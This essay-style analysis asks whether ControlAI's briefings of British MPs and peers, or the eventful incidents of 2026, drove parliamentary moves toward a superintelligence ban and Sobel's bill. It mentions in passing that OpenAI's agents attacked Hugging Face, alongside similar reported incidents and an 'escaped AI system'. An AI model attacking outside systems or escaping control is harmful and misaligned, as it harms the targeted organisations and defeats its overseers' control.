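Some of what happened in Parliament can easily be traced to ControlAI. Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt both thanked the group in the debates they opened in January 2026, and Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for part of what she knew. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence began as ControlAI's draft. Without that draft, another MP might have proposed some kind of AI bill in 2026, but it almost certainly would have been a different one. ControlAI's influence on the December 2025 Westminster Hall debate is less clear, because Iqbal Mohamed had prepared for it with PauseAI.

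These examples show that contact with ControlAI led a few lawmakers to act. It's harder to say whether signing the list did. The same conversation could have led a lawmaker both to sign and to give a speech, in which case the speech would have happened without the list. Of five MPs a critic picked from the list at random, only one had spoken about superintelligence.

The list may have helped in a different way, by making it safer for the few active members to speak. García Martínez describes a bet that awareness would "compound rather than reset with each new conversation". Lord Clement-Jones mentioned the number of supporters in the Lords, which suggests that he thought it would impress his colleagues. But to test the idea, ControlAI would have to ask the active members what the list meant to them, or compare them with lawmakers who were briefed before the list existed.

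### The incidents of 2026

Any account of the briefings' effect has to separate it from the effect of a very eventful year.

| Date | Outside events | Steps in British politics |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to February 2026 | | Debates in Westminster Hall and the Lords; Baroness Berger's question to ministers |
| 5 May 2026 | | ControlAI has 125 supporters |
| July and August | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; Anthropic and Meta report similar incidents | Sobel urges the Lords to take up the kill switch |
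| 4 September | | A Commons committee questions the AI minister about OpenAI's agents |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, warns that AI could kill everyone | Sobel introduces his bill and the government rejects it |
| 11 September | | More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister to back the bill |
| Rest of September | Company chiefs call for a slower pace; public concern rises quickly | The human rights committee calls for an AI bill; Darren Jones appeals to the United Nations |
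| Late November | Cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions | |
| 30 November | | Andy Burnham warns of a "tipping point" |

The events in the table up to May came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the 125 signatures or the winter debates. García Martínez notes that sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, but deepfakes don't explain why peers were debating a moratorium on superintelligence. ControlAI has a strong claim to much of the credit for that debate. Ministers, however, didn't change their position and kept pointing to existing regulators.

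Coxon's warning can't have inspired Sobel's bill either. Sobel introduced the bill on the same Tuesday that, according to Solender, Coxon posted the warning, and ControlAI had already worked on the text with a parliamentary lawyer. The summer's incidents may well have influenced the timing, though, and they gave Sobel a much better argument than he would have had in the spring. The letter to Burnham came three days after Coxon's post, when a frightened public was paying attention, so it is impossible to say how many of its signatories would have signed in June.

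Events had a large effect in Washington. Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. ControlAI had reported briefing only 18 members by the spring. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, attributes the change to the attack on Hugging Face and then to Coxon's resignation. It also quotes a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Congress doesn't show what events would have done without any briefings, since the Center for AI Policy and others had held hundreds of meetings there, but more than two years of those meetings had passed without anything like the same result.

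### What moved the British government?

When Burnham warned the Liaison Committee at the end of November, he cited the AI Security Institute's advice and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He also cited the prospect of AI that improves itself, which he said had "come a lot closer in recent months", Associated Press reported. International Business Times UK reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham had also discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

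Neither report mentions ControlAI or its supporters, though a prime minister might not acknowledge a campaign that had influenced him. García Martínez had briefed the Prime Minister's office by February 2026, but Keir Starmer was prime minister then. The change of leader is another possible explanation, since Starmer had promoted AI mainly as a source of growth and Burnham might have been more cautious even without the briefings.

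The best sign of the campaign's influence is Burnham's plan to seek an agreement on AI through Britain's G20 presidency, as the September letter had asked. But a prime minister looking for a theme that autumn could easily have chosen AI without 70 parliamentarians suggesting it, and he left out the ban they had asked for. Binding law may also be some way off, since Mondaq expects the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, no earlier than late 2027.

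### Did the briefings prepare lawmakers?

The briefings might have mattered even if they didn't cause the change of mood. ControlAI may have prepared a group of lawmakers who then knew what to ask for when the incidents came. By 8 September it had a finished bill, an MP to introduce it and 93 supporters at Westminster who might sign a letter. Many members of Congress were much less prepared that week, and Solender describes federal lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

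Something other than a briefing can prepare a legislator to act. thezvi credits Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which had convinced Greg Casar of the danger, with preparing him to react to the summer's events. Sanders and Casar introduced their bills about two weeks after Coxon's warning. That would have been difficult if both men had been new to the subject.

Results from the southern legislature hint that an earlier message can make a later one more effective. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer estimated that support rose by 11.8 points among members who had been briefed and whose officemate had been too, more than the 8 points expected from adding the separate effects. Zelizer concludes that colleagues' cues complement other information instead of replacing it. A briefing followed by a real incident might work in a similar way. However, the extra 3.8 points could be chance, and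 the bill was about veterans' scholarships, a very different subject from an escaped AI system.

The preparation theory would be in doubt if legislatures had moved just as far without briefings. Governments did move roughly as far without them. Finland, Norway, Ireland and others joined the September call at the United Nations for stronger oversight, although ControlAI had reported no briefings in those countries. Their request is close to Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, so the incidents and the British government's own advisers can explain most of what that government did.

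The evidence from legislators is more favourable to ControlAI. No comparable group of German members signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. Germany's rules make it harder for individual members to introduce bills, which explains why there was no bill, but the rules don't explain why members didn't sign a letter. However, the German Greens responded to the incidents with a substantial motion, even though ControlAI had barely started in their parliament. The motion requested a study of emergency shutdowns, which resemble the kill switch that Sobel had proposed.

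The incidents would probably have made British parliamentarians demand stricter oversight even if ControlAI had never visited them. But the incidents are much less likely to explain why more than 70 parliamentarians asked for a ban three days after ministers had rejected it, in support of a bill that ControlAI had drafted.
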